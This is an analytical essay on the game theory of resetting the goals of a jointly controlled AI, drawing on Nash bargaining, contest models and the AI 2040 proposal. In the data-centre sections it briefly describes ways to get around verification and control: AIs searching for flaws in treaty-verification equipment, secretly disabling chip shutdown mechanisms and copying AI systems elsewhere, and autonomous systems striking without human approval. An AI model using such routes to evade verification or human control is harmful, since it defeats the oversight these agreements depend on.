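# Building threat capacity before the goals of a jointly controlled AI are renegotiated

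## Shared control of an AI and the scheduled reset of its goals

A jointly controlled AI is an AI whose goals several parties set by agreement, so that no party can change them alone. The parties may be states, companies or other institutions. Each has a share in the system, meaning either the weight its interests carry in the AI's goals or the part of the AI's output that serves it. The parties could fix these shares permanently or agree to renegotiate them on known dates. A scheduled renegotiation is called a reset.

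Resets are attractive because nobody can foresee what division will look fair or last in twenty years. But if the new shares depend on what each party could obtain without the agreement, each party gains by making itself stronger before the reset, whether through weapons, industry or a separate AI programme. Much of this spending adds nothing to the value the AI produces. It either changes who receives that value or has no net effect because the parties' efforts cancel out.

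No jointly controlled AI with scheduled goal resets exists, and few authors have written about how such resets would affect the parties' behaviour. The relevant work comes from the economics of conflict, bargaining theory, political philosophy, a small technical literature on machines that serve several people at once, and recent proposals for international AI projects. Applying this work to resets relies mostly on inference.

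The usual argument for sharing an AI is that two states that cannot agree on what a common system should do may each build their own, in a hurry and with less attention to safety. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, argue that everyone loses in such a race, and that AI designs better suited to joint ownership could make sharing more likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, added that which group's values an AI serves matters far less than whether it serves any group's values at all. Governments can also slow a race by agreeing to restrain development, as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends for the United States and China. Joint control goes further because the parties must also agree on the AI's goals.

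### What a share can be

In the simplest formal account, the AI has one goal, a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. A party's utility is a number that measures how much it values an outcome. With two parties, the AI maximises $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$, where the weights add up to 1, and the parties bargain over the weights. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for this form. When the parties hold the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another.

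A party's share of the benefits can differ from its weight in the AI's goals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half. Above two thirds, it gives her the whole cake. A renegotiation that raised her weight from 0.5 to 0.65 would therefore not change the division, but a further increase to 0.7 would leave Bob with no cake.

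In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) describes a starker case. One AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants the same for staples, and neither values a smaller amount. An AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better odds, however slight the difference, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge. It would accept a nearly even chance of having its goal pursued, but an AI that maximises a fixed sum has no reason to choose by coin toss when one goal has better odds.

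The parties could instead divide the AI's computing power or its income. Each share is then a fraction, which is easy to state and to adjust in small steps. But each party runs its own part for its own purposes, so the parties must trade to put each resource to its best use, which a single system would do without any trade.

The parties could also vote on the AI's instructions. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) includes a draft treaty that would let them do so. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founding countries 15 per cent between them, and countries that keep certain rules 10 per cent, with 23 per cent left for later members to buy. Votes would follow equity,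 except that companies that buy in would get no vote. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Limits on the "model spec", which sets out what the AI should aim at, would need two thirds of the votes, and Forethought's summary of the plan adds the consent of two thirds of the founders.

Votes have thresholds too. On these figures, the United States could carry ordinary decisions alone. It would need partners to change the AI's goals, but nobody could change them without it. If a reset cut its share from 52 to 40 per cent, it could no longer carry ordinary decisions alone but would keep its veto over the goals. How much a party would spend to gain a few percentage points depends on whether they would take it past a threshold.

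### Weights that move by a rule agreed in advance

Fixed weights can also rule out bets that both parties would welcome, which is the main subject of Critch's paper. Parties that disagree about the world can often both expect to do better by betting on the disagreement. In the cake example, Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Both would welcome a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, compared with 20 from an even split. Critch proves that no policy with fixed weights can give both of them 27.

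Dai had described a related problem nine years earlier. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each would gain 3 units of value from the contents but lose 2 by trying a combination. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects a gain of 2.7 and would try its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect a gain of 1.35, and try neither. The two AIs would foresee this and stay separate.

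Critch's theorem describes every efficient policy for parties with different beliefs. The machine judges how well an action serves a party by that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed:

$$\text{working weight of party } j = w_j \times P_j(\text{observations, given the machine's actions})$$

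If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1. The ratio is nine to one, well beyond the point at which the robot gives her the whole cake. Over time, the robot gives more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict its observations. If the parties hold the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same amount, so the relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

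The weights in this scheme change a good deal, but the parties agree on the rule for changing them before the machine exists. What a party builds afterwards is not part of the rule. A country that doubles its army does not raise the probability that its earlier beliefs gave to the machine's observations. Critch does not discuss arming, so this is an inference from his theorem. It has a gap, because a party that could bring about the events it had bet on would win its own bets. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case where the parties keep some control over the system after its creation or go on living in the world where it acts.

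The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also efficient, though no two nations would agree on it. Narrowing the choice requires knowing each party's "best alternative to negotiated agreement" (BATNA). Critch lists the absence of BATNAs first among the theorem's limitations. He also warns that a party may exaggerate its BATNA to obtain a higher weight.

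### What changes when the parties bargain again

The BATNA, which the theorem leaves out, is central at a reset. The parties bargain on the scheduled day rather than being bound by a formula that runs on the machine's observations. Each brings the alternatives it has by then, so any capability that it has gained or its rival has lost since the last meeting affects its bargaining position.

Forethought's draft treaty sets such a date. Members must replace its interim terms with definitive ones within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The draft contains no formula for the new shares. It follows the model of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the American vote there was 60.1 per cent under the interim terms of 1964 and was capped at 40 per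 cent in 1973. Forethought also lists threats that might persuade the United States to join the project, such as withholding chip-making equipment or starting a rival AGI programme. If other members could still carry out those threats when the interim terms ran out, they could make them again.

The clearest example of shares set by power is the values handshake, an idea from informal writing about superintelligence. Two AIs with different goals could fight, but a war would destroy resources and might leave even the winner too weak to resist a third party. If both can predict the odds, they would also learn little from fighting. So they merge into a new AI whose goals combine theirs in proportion to each side's chance of winning. In the standard illustration, one AI wants paperclips and has a 60 per cent chance of victory, the other wants thumbtacks and has a 40 per cent chance, and the merged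 AI pursues a 60–40 mix.

On an optimistic view, AIs can agree to a handshake, in which they merge into a shared successor, without an arms race first. If they can foresee how a race would go, they can bargain as though it had already happened and avoid the expense. A weapon that one side could build would then count in the bargaining even if that side never built it. This argument depends on both sides agreeing about the odds and on the merger being final. Once the original AIs have handed over to their successor, neither of them is left to arm. The parties to a reset, however, continue to exist between one reset date and the next, with their own armies, budgets and laboratories, and they can use the interval to change the odds.

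A jointly controlled AI with scheduled resets must also remain alterable. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* raises a related worry that an AI people can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one they cannot alter in the same way. A handshake is attractive because it guarantees a successor that will keep serving both sets of values, but if the AI's goals are due to be reset, that guarantee lasts only until the next reset.

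### An example with two parties

A small numerical example fixes the terms. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no published source.

Two parties, A and B, control an AI that is worth 100 units to them together while their agreement holds. Each party's share is a part of the 100, so whatever one party gains in a reset, the other loses. This model fits best when the parties divide the AI's output. If their shares are weights or votes instead, the same change in bargaining strength might have no effect or a very large one.

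If the agreement breaks down, the parties fight or run separate AI programmes, and 40 units are destroyed. A party's outside option is what it can expect to get if it leaves the agreement or the agreement fails. When A and B are equally strong, each can expect half of the remaining 60, so each has an outside option of 30. This pair of payoffs, 30 and 30, is called the threat point or disagreement point. Threat capacity is any military, economic or AI capability that raises a party's own payoff from breakdown or lowers the other's.

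The parties still need a division rule, which sets each party's share at a reset based on outside options or other facts. One simple rule gives each party the value of its outside option plus half of what the agreement saves. The table applies this rule to three situations.

| Situation | Threat point (A, B) | Saved by agreeing | Shares (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 30, 30 | 40 | 50, 50 |
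| A has a 60% chance of winning what is left | 36, 24 | 40 | 56, 44 |
| Equal strength, but A could destroy a further 20 of B's units | 30, 10 | 60 | 60, 40 |

A 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 56 units under the rule in the table and 60 under a values handshake, because the handshake applies the odds to all 100 units, whereas the rule applies them only to the 60 that would survive a breakdown. In the last row, A's share rises by 10 even though A's weapon would bring A nothing in a breakdown and would leave the two parties worse off in total.

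The parties still have outside options when their shares are fixed in advance. Critch and Russell state that their scheme requires the parties to remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. Suppose B has lost several bets and its share has fallen to 20, while a breakdown would still give it 30. B now has a reason to walk out or to demand new terms, even if the agreement sets no date for renegotiation. If B walks out, the two parties together lose 40 units. A reset that brought B's share back above 30 would remove that reason.

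The reset can itself waste resources. If A and B each spend 5 units on threat capacity beforehand and their efforts cancel out, the shares are 50 and 50, as they would have been anyway, and 10 units are lost. On these numbers, the reset is worthwhile only if it removes a risk of breakdown greater than one in four. Both the spending and the risk, and therefore whether the reset is worthwhile, depend on how the parties divide the AI's value, how long they have to prepare, and what they can see of each other's preparations.

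## What counts as threat capacity when the asset is an AI

A party can prepare for a reset in three ways. It can improve what it would have on its own, for example by training a second AI. It can acquire the means to harm the other party if the talks fail, and it can protect itself against harm the other party might do. All of these count as threat capacity, but some would make a breakdown less harmful and others would make it far worse.

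### Choosing threats before bargaining

John Nash modelled such preparations in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In an earlier paper, he had taken the threat point as given and argued that the parties would settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over it. In the 1953 model, the parties' choices determine the threat point. Each party commits to a threat, an action it must carry out if they fail to agree, and tells the other party what it is. Each then demands a payoff. If some agreement satisfies both demands, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats.

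When the parties can divide the value of the agreement in any proportion, Nash's solution is the rule from the two-party example, the outside option plus half of what the agreement saves. If a breakdown would give A $d_A$ units and B $d_B$ units, A's share of the 100 units is

$$d_A + \frac{100 - d_A - d_B}{2} = 50 + \frac{d_A - d_B}{2}$$

A's share therefore depends only on the gap between the two breakdown payoffs. A gains half a unit by either adding one unit to its own breakdown payoff or taking one away from B's. A can gain from a threat even if carrying it out would hurt A, provided that it would hurt B more. Suppose a breakdown would leave each party with 30 units, and A builds a weapon that would destroy 20 of B's units and 8 of its own. The threat point moves to 22 for A and 10 for B, and A's share rises from 50 to 56.

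B can do the same. Each party wants to widen the gap in its own favour, so one party's gain at this stage is the other's loss. The table shows some possible results, excluding the cost of building the capabilities. The weapons in the table do no damage to their owners.

| Capabilities | Threat point (A, B) | Shares (A, B) | Units a breakdown would destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party has prepared | 30, 30 | 50, 50 | 40 |
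| A has a second AI that would save it 10 units | 40, 30 | 55, 45 | 30 |
| A can destroy 20 of B's units | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 60 |
| Each can destroy 20 of the other's units | 10, 10 | 50, 50 | 80 |
| Both have weapons, but A can block B's | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 60 |

When both parties have weapons, they divide the 100 units as they would if neither did, but a breakdown would now destroy twice as much. Protection gains A nothing while B is unarmed, but once both are armed it gains A 10 units, as much as the weapon did.

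Nash recognised that carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it. A threat therefore has force only if something compels that party to follow through, and his model assumes that something does. Governments and companies can often back down, and their rivals know that they can.

### AI capabilities as threat capacity

Chips and data centres mainly improve a party's position outside the agreement, because with enough computing power it could leave and train or run an AI for itself. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique of *AI 2040*, describes China as well behind the United States in computing power. *AI 2040* presents a scenario set around 2030 and assumes that, just before the deal it proposes, the United States holds 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 8 per cent and all other countries 12 per cent. A data centre improves its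 owner's position less if the other party could easily destroy it.

A separate frontier model, one about as capable as any in the world, is the closest substitute for the shared system. Its bargaining value depends on how far it leads the rival's model and how long that lead would last. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he argued that much Chinese progress comes from copying American ideas. If he is right, a country can improve its outside option without matching its rival's spending.

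Cyber capability can both harm a rival and protect its owner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which states meet any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A party that can sabotage its rival's separate AI programme reduces what the rival could gain by leaving a joint one. Forethought also raises the possibility that a party could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the equipment that verifies an agreement, and then build up other capabilities unseen.

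Control of a supply chain works more slowly. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) points out that only a few companies can design AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. A party that cuts off supplies leaves its rival's existing data centres running but limits what the rival can add, so it would need to act well before a reset to affect the new shares.

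American export controls on chips are the clearest current example of this kind of leverage. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the controls had probably made a deal between the United States and China less likely. His main concern was smuggling, though some people blame the ill feeling the controls cause. If the Chinese government does not know where smuggled chips have gone, it cannot prove that it is keeping to an agreement, even if it wants to. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them. This leverage also depends on domestic politics. According to Forethought, Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove controls on its chips.

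A lead in computing power affects whether the parties reach an agreement and on what terms. Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal if it concludes that it cannot catch up, and thinks the United States may be less willing because it is ahead. Under Nash's rule, the stronger party always does better by agreeing than by breaking off, but a party that expects its lead to grow may prefer to wait.

The power to disable the shared system favours the party with more to fall back on, even though using it would lower both parties' payoffs. Suppose each party has a switch that would destroy the shared AI. A has a separate system worth 20 units and B has none. If either party would use its switch in a breakdown, the threat point is 20 for A and 0 for B, and A gets 60 of the 100 units. If the shared system would instead survive a breakdown and leave each party with 30 units in total, A would get only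 50.

### Why guns and butter are hard to separate

Economic models of conflict usually have each party divide its resources between guns, which help it seize or keep wealth, and butter, which stands for everything people consume. A resource used for one is not available for the other. Computing power does not divide in this way. In *AI 2040*, the data centres running the AIs that cure diseases and raise incomes would also shorten a breakout, in which one party abandons the agreement and rushes to build a far more powerful AI. Alexander reports that the growth from these data centres pays for an American citizens' dividend of $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

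Economic growth can itself become threat capacity. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. If the two began at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large as China's after ten years, and the United States could crush China even if neither country had spent anything on arms. In the scenario, governments respond by restricting AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

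A party can therefore hold a great deal of threat capacity without having wasted anything. One way to identify the waste is to compare what a party builds before a reset with what it would have built if nothing could ever change its share. It would have built that second amount for its ordinary uses, so none of it is waste, however threatening it looks to the other party. Any waste lies in the extra building, and it equals the extra cost minus the value of whatever the extra capacity produces in ordinary use:

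$$\text{waste} = (C_1 - C_0) - (V_1 - V_0)$$

Here, $C$ is the party's spending and $V$ is the value of the resulting medicines, services and other output. The subscript 0 refers to permanent shares and 1 to shares that a reset could change. Suppose A would spend 10 units on data centres under permanent shares and produce 14 units of value. With a reset ahead, it would spend 16 and produce 17. The extra 6 units of spending add 3 units of value, so the waste is 3. Counting all 16 units as wasted on threat capacity would overstate the waste more than fivefold.

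Nobody can observe what a party would have built under permanent shares, so inspectors would need indirect signs, such as idle capacity. *AI 2040* lets countries keep some chips in "cold storage", where the other side cannot destroy them. Stored chips do no useful work, so their main value is as insurance against the deal's failure. Another sign is a party paying extra for features its ordinary uses do not need. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between chips would make a data centre extremely inefficient for training new models but still able to serve customers. A party that only serves customers yet pays for fast connections between its chips is probably buying the ability to break out.

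The test measures wasted resources but not danger. A data centre that earns back its cost many times over could still make a breakdown more destructive, and the argument over *AI 2040* centres on this possibility.

### The build-up in AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Companies would otherwise have built it by 2030, but it arrives in 2040. The two countries send new chips to data centres that both can audit, and they require companies to publish their research on training AI. Each country regulates its own companies, so the plan does not create a jointly controlled AI, but it shows how two rivals might accumulate threat capacity while an agreement between them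 is working.

The deal holds back improvements in AI software but lets computing power grow. Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that the world's AI computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. It calls this "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, companies and governments could use all of it at once for an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and improve themselves ever faster.

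How much faster the explosion would be depends on how much additional computing power speeds up research. Forethought, citing the AI Futures Project, uses a fivefold increase in research speed for every tenfold increase in computing power. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a rougher guess of threefold for the same increase. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

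| Year the deal collapses | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Duration if tenfold means 5 times faster | Duration if tenfold means 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about 15 days | about 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 14 hours | about 4 or 5 days |

The later figures are especially uncertain. Some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a laboratory has, so a year's research probably cannot be done in a day unless researchers find ways around nearly all such delays. But even the slowest case in the table would leave governments less than six weeks to respond.

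Software also counts as threat capacity. Under the plan, companies can search for new algorithms but must publish them, and the participating governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using the forbidden algorithms immediately. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge to attempt an intelligence explosion would also rise during the 2030s, and each might be tempted to start one for fear that another would do so first.

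Whether this makes the plan a bad idea depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Forethought says that someone who already thinks human extinction is 99 per cent likely in an intelligence explosion loses little if the explosion goes 100 times faster. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion without the plan, and the risk of extinction would have been 10 per cent, the plan's build-up could create a new danger.

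Forethought leans towards the reverse policy, which would ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. After a collapse, countries would still have to build the chips, which takes time. Forethought also argues that governments could later allow more computing power, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres they had already built. Its main reservation is that more computing power is probably a safer route to capable AI than new software. Developers could run very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. Software is also more likely to leak to secret projects.

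Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of the plan along these lines, but he gave several reasons for preferring his own. Governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. New kinds of AI are more likely than larger copies of existing ones to defeat the methods that keep AI under control. Extra computing power would also let developers use a safe technique that needed ten times as much of it. These safety arguments also matter for bargaining. Even an enormous lead in chips can disappear in a breakdown, whereas an algorithm that both sides know stays with both and gives neither a lead.

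### Threatening to destroy the data centres

The plan addresses the danger of new computing power with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country could seize or destroy them with less risk of a wider war. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each side could eliminate the other's new computing power, returning both to roughly where they stood before the deal.

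The two countries would have similar switches, but the United States would have a much larger reserve of chips. According to Forethought, the plan gives the United States 35 per cent of computing power in 2040, China 20 per cent and the rest of the world 45 per cent. The chips in cold storage keep the earlier split of 80, 8 and 12 per cent. If the two governments destroyed all the other chips, China's computing power would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

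Nash's formula shows what this difference could be worth. In this version of the earlier 100-unit example, the parties are the United States and China, and each country's chance of prevailing after a breakdown equals its fraction of their combined computing power. If the data centres survive and 60 units are left, the threat point is about 38 and 22, which gives the United States a share of 58. If the countries destroy the data centres and only 40 units are left, the threat point is about 36 and 4, and the American share rises to 66. With these illustrative numbers, the threat of destruction helps the United States as long as more than 20 units would survive.

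Factors other than computing power would also affect the outcome. Forethought points out that China has an industrial advantage and would keep its access to the best algorithms and probably to the best chip technology. An economy that relied less on AI might also recover sooner. Under different assumptions, the switch could favour China. In either case, the countries could gain very different amounts from identical switches.

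The deal also changes the parties' outside options before anyone uses a switch, because it lets China catch up. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. Forethought considers this a serious drawback and would prefer a version closer to the present balance. Kokotajlo considers spreading AI power across several countries one of the plan's main purposes.

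Forethought most doubts whether either government would use its switch. Nuclear deterrence works when fear of retaliation holds each country back. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. To prevent rapid rebuilding, governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

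Kokotajlo replied to 80,000 Hours that using the switch should be harmful enough that governments would do it to stop something worse, such as a rival about to gain complete dominance, but not in a quarrel over tariffs. He accepted that they might also hold back when a dangerous project seemed likely to turn out well. In that case, the country running the project would ignore the threat and carry on. He thinks several years of slower and more open research would still have left the world better prepared than it is now.

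Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. Nash's model assumes that parties are compelled to carry out their threats, and such a system would provide that compulsion. If the system attacked only in response to secret training, neither party could use it to demand a larger share in a reset. If it also attacked when the parties failed to agree on new shares, the destruction would become part of the threat point.

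Under this scheme, a country that protects its own data centres can also threaten the deal. A country preparing to break the deal could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, copy its AI systems elsewhere and send troops to defend its data centres. Forethought therefore proposes keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres. A third strong party would complicate the scheme further. If some European data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could not destroy them all without Chinese help, and China and Europe might break the deal together.

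### Disputes without a decision procedure

*AI 2040* has much less detail about how governments would settle disagreements short of destruction. In one episode, they stop a training practice after most nations, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. Critics object that agreements usually exist to replace contests of strength with rules, and that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how lesser disputes would be settled. A government might also use its switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A breakout could also be harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts could argue for weeks about whether a research project amounted to one.

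The team behind the plan replies that they debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. They believe open research and destructible data centres would be an improvement even without one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo described a hypothetical dispute in which some governments consider a new training method dangerous. Those governments would object, argue and perhaps threaten tariffs, extra controls or exclusion from the Olympics. He regards this as ordinary diplomacy, with the destruction of data centres reserved for extreme cases.

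At a reset, a vote weighted by bargaining clout would divide the shares roughly according to relative threat capacity. A country that expected such a vote would have reason to increase its clout beforehand. Under this plan, it could do that by building data centres that the agreement allows and its own citizens want.

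## How a coming reset leads each party to build

How much a party builds before a reset depends on how much its spending would raise its share and how much it expects the other party to spend. Economists call this a contest. In the 100-unit example, the standard contest model predicts that each party will spend 15 units on threat capacity and gain nothing from it.

### Spending before a single reset

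A contest function turns the parties' spending on threat capacity into their chances of prevailing after a breakdown. In the simplest version, each party's chance equals its fraction of the total spending. If A spends $x_1$ and B spends $x_2$, A's chance is

$$p = \frac{x_1}{x_1 + x_2}$$

Two parties that spend the same amount have even chances, and a party that spends twice as much as its rival has a chance of two in three.

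A breakdown destroys 40 of the 100 units and leaves 60 to the winner, so A's outside option is $60p$. At the reset, A receives this amount plus half of the 40 units that the agreement saves. After paying for its threat capacity, A keeps

$$60p + 20 - x_1$$

If neither party spent anything, each would keep 50. But if B spent nothing, A could spend one unit and be certain to win, which would raise its share to 80. B has the same opportunity, so neither can count on the other to spend nothing. The table shows what the parties keep if each must choose between spending 5 and spending 15.

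| | B spends 5 | B spends 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 5 | A keeps 45, B keeps 45 | A keeps 30, B keeps 50 |
| A spends 15 | A keeps 50, B keeps 30 | A keeps 35, B keeps 35 |

Whatever B does, A keeps 5 more units by spending 15 than by spending 5, and B faces the same choice. Each therefore spends 15 and keeps 35, although each would keep 45 if both spent only 5.

The parties arrive at the same figure when they can spend any amount. An extra unit of spending by A raises its share by $60x_2/(x_1+x_2)^2$, and A gains from spending more as long as this exceeds 1. When both parties spend the same amount $x$, the expression becomes $15/x$, which equals 1 when $x$ is 15. At that point, neither party can gain by changing only its own spending. The shares are 50 and 50, as they would have been without any spending, so the parties have wasted 30 of the 100 units even though they never fought.

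Parties that expected to fight would also spend 15 each, because an extra unit of spending adds the same amount to $60p$ whether or not they later agree. Each would then expect to keep 15 instead of 35. The agreement saves the 40 units that a fight would destroy but none of the 30 that the parties spend preparing for one. Even that saving is not assured, because fighting is always a possible outcome in this model, as Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas point out in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (2012). Either party can start a fight, and a party that expects an attack cannot prevent it by choosing peace.

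The parties' task is easier in the model than it would be in practice, because they know each other's capabilities when they bargain and neither minds taking risks. If they could hide what they had built, each would have reason to exaggerate its strength, and they might fight because they disagreed about their odds of winning.

### What determines the amount of waste

The same reasoning works for other stakes and other division rules. Let $V$ be the value that the parties divide at the reset and $w$ the power weight, the fraction of the shares that follows relative threat capacity. The parties divide the rest equally, so A's share is

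$$V\left(wp + \frac{1-w}{2}\right)$$

Each party then spends $wV/4$, and together they waste $wV/2$. In the example, $w$ is 0.6 and $V$ is 100, so they waste 30 units. If the shares followed the odds completely, as in a values handshake, $w$ would be 1 and they would waste 50. If threat capacity had no effect on the shares, they would waste nothing, but a rule that ignores strength works only if neither party would rather fight.

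Under Nash's rule, the power weight equals the fraction of the value that would survive a breakdown. A costlier breakdown therefore lowers the spending:

| Units a breakdown would destroy | Spending by each party | Total waste |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 40 | 15 | 30 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 |

Threat capacity helps a party win only what would survive a breakdown. If a breakdown would destroy 80 of 100 units, the parties compete for the remaining 20 and split the 80 equally, because neither can obtain those 80 without the agreement. Raising the destruction from 40 to 80 units would reduce preparation by 20 units but destroy 40 more if the agreement failed, so the parties would gain on average only if the chance of a breakdown stayed below one half. Greater destruction reduces preparation only if it falls on whatever the winner would take, not on one party alone.

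The waste also depends on how strongly spending affects the odds. In a more general contest function, A's chance of winning is $x_1^m/(x_1^m + x_2^m)$. Spending twice as much as the rival gives a 67 per cent chance of winning when $m$ is 1, but only 59 per cent when $m$ is one half, because luck plays a greater part when $m$ is lower. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) call $m$ the effectiveness of conflict. Each party spends $mwV/4$, so halving $m$ in the example would halve the waste to 15 units.

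AI could push $m$ upwards. If a small lead in a separate AI programme soon became a large one, slightly more spending could decide who prevailed. But nobody knows the right value of $m$. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of contest functions from real conflicts when they wrote. Some models also make the odds depend on the difference between the parties' spending instead of the ratio, and the simple contest may then have no settled level of spending. The figure of 15 units is therefore an illustration of the incentive, not a forecast.

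Adding parties increases the total waste, a result Garfinkel and colleagues state without giving figures. If $N$ equally strong parties divided the 100 units by the same kind of rule, with a power weight of 0.6, they would waste a total of $60(N-1)/N$ units. Two parties would waste 30 units, three would waste 40 and five would waste 48. Each party spends less than it would against a single rival, but the total rises because there are more parties. This calculation assumes that every party would fight alone in a breakdown, whereas real parties would probably form alliances.

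The parties also waste more if the resources they spend would otherwise have gone into the shared AI. So far, we have assumed that the AI is worth 100 units whatever they spend. Suppose instead that A and B each own 50 units of computing power, and the AI is worth as much as the computing power they put into it. Each unit that A diverts to its own military lowers the AI's value by one unit, but A loses only about half a unit because B would have received the other half. The guns-and-butter model in the Garfinkel and Skaperdas survey implies that each party would then divert 18.75 units, reducing the AI's value from 100 to 62.5.

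### When one party can build more cheaply

Suppose A can build threat capacity at half of B's cost. It might have cheaper electricity, its own chip factories or better engineers. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now stand for the capacity each party builds, so that A pays half a unit for each unit of capacity and B pays a full one. Each builds until another unit of capacity would add no more to its share than it costs:

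$$\frac{60x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{60x_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = 1$$

Dividing one equation by the other shows that A builds twice as much capacity as B. A builds about 26.7 units and B about 13.3, so A's chance of prevailing is two in three. The shares are 60 and 40.

Each party spends about 13.3 units, so the total waste is about 26.7, slightly less than before. B has less reason to spend because its money buys less of an advantage, and A can spend a little less because B does. In this model, waste is highest when the parties are evenly matched. If A could build at a quarter of B's cost, its share would rise to 68 and the waste would fall to about 19.

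The parties waste less when A pays half the cost, but they build more capacity in total, 40 units instead of the 30 they built when both paid full cost. If the cost fell by half for both, each would build 30 units and still pay 15 for them. Waste would return to 30, and total capacity would be 60 units, double what it was at full cost. So if weapons became equally cheaper for both parties, through AI or otherwise, that alone would not reduce what they spend.

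The same arithmetic applies to capabilities with ordinary uses. If every data centre earned back half its cost by serving customers, the parties would build twice as many and waste as much as before. If a capability fully paid for itself, parties preparing for a reset would have no reason to stop building it.

Hosting the shared system could have a similar effect. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe contest functions in which a defender is more likely to win when both sides spend the same. If A hosted the AI's data centres and had a two-in-three chance of winning with equal spending, each party would spend about 13.3 units and the shares would again be 60 and 40, so B would have good reason to care where the AI was built.

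Greater wealth alone does not give a party a larger share here. A party with enough resources to spend 15 units on threat capacity will not spend more just because it has 1,000. Jack Hirshleifer called a related result the paradox of power. In his guns-and-butter model, a poorer side can spend as much on arms as a richer one and get an equal share of what the two produce, if the wealth gap is not too large. When $m$ is 1, this requires the poorer side to have more than a third of the richer side's resources.

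A more productive party can end up weaker than its rival, because it gives up more output for each unit of resources it turns into arms and so arms less. In the version Garfinkel and Skaperdas present, a party four times as productive as its rival would have only a one-in-three chance of winning. This result depends on a clear division between arms and production. If the same data centres serve both, higher productivity could strengthen a party's position instead.

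### From lobbying to armed conflict

The contest function came into economics through the study of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture wealth instead of creating it. The usual example is companies lobbying a government for a monopoly. One company gets the monopoly, but none gets back what it spent on lobbying. Gordon Tullock used the formula in 1980 to work out how much they would spend. With two equally able companies and $m$ equal to 1, each spends a quarter of the prize, so together they spend half of it. The parties in the reset example also waste half of what they compete for, but they compete for only 60 of the 100 units.

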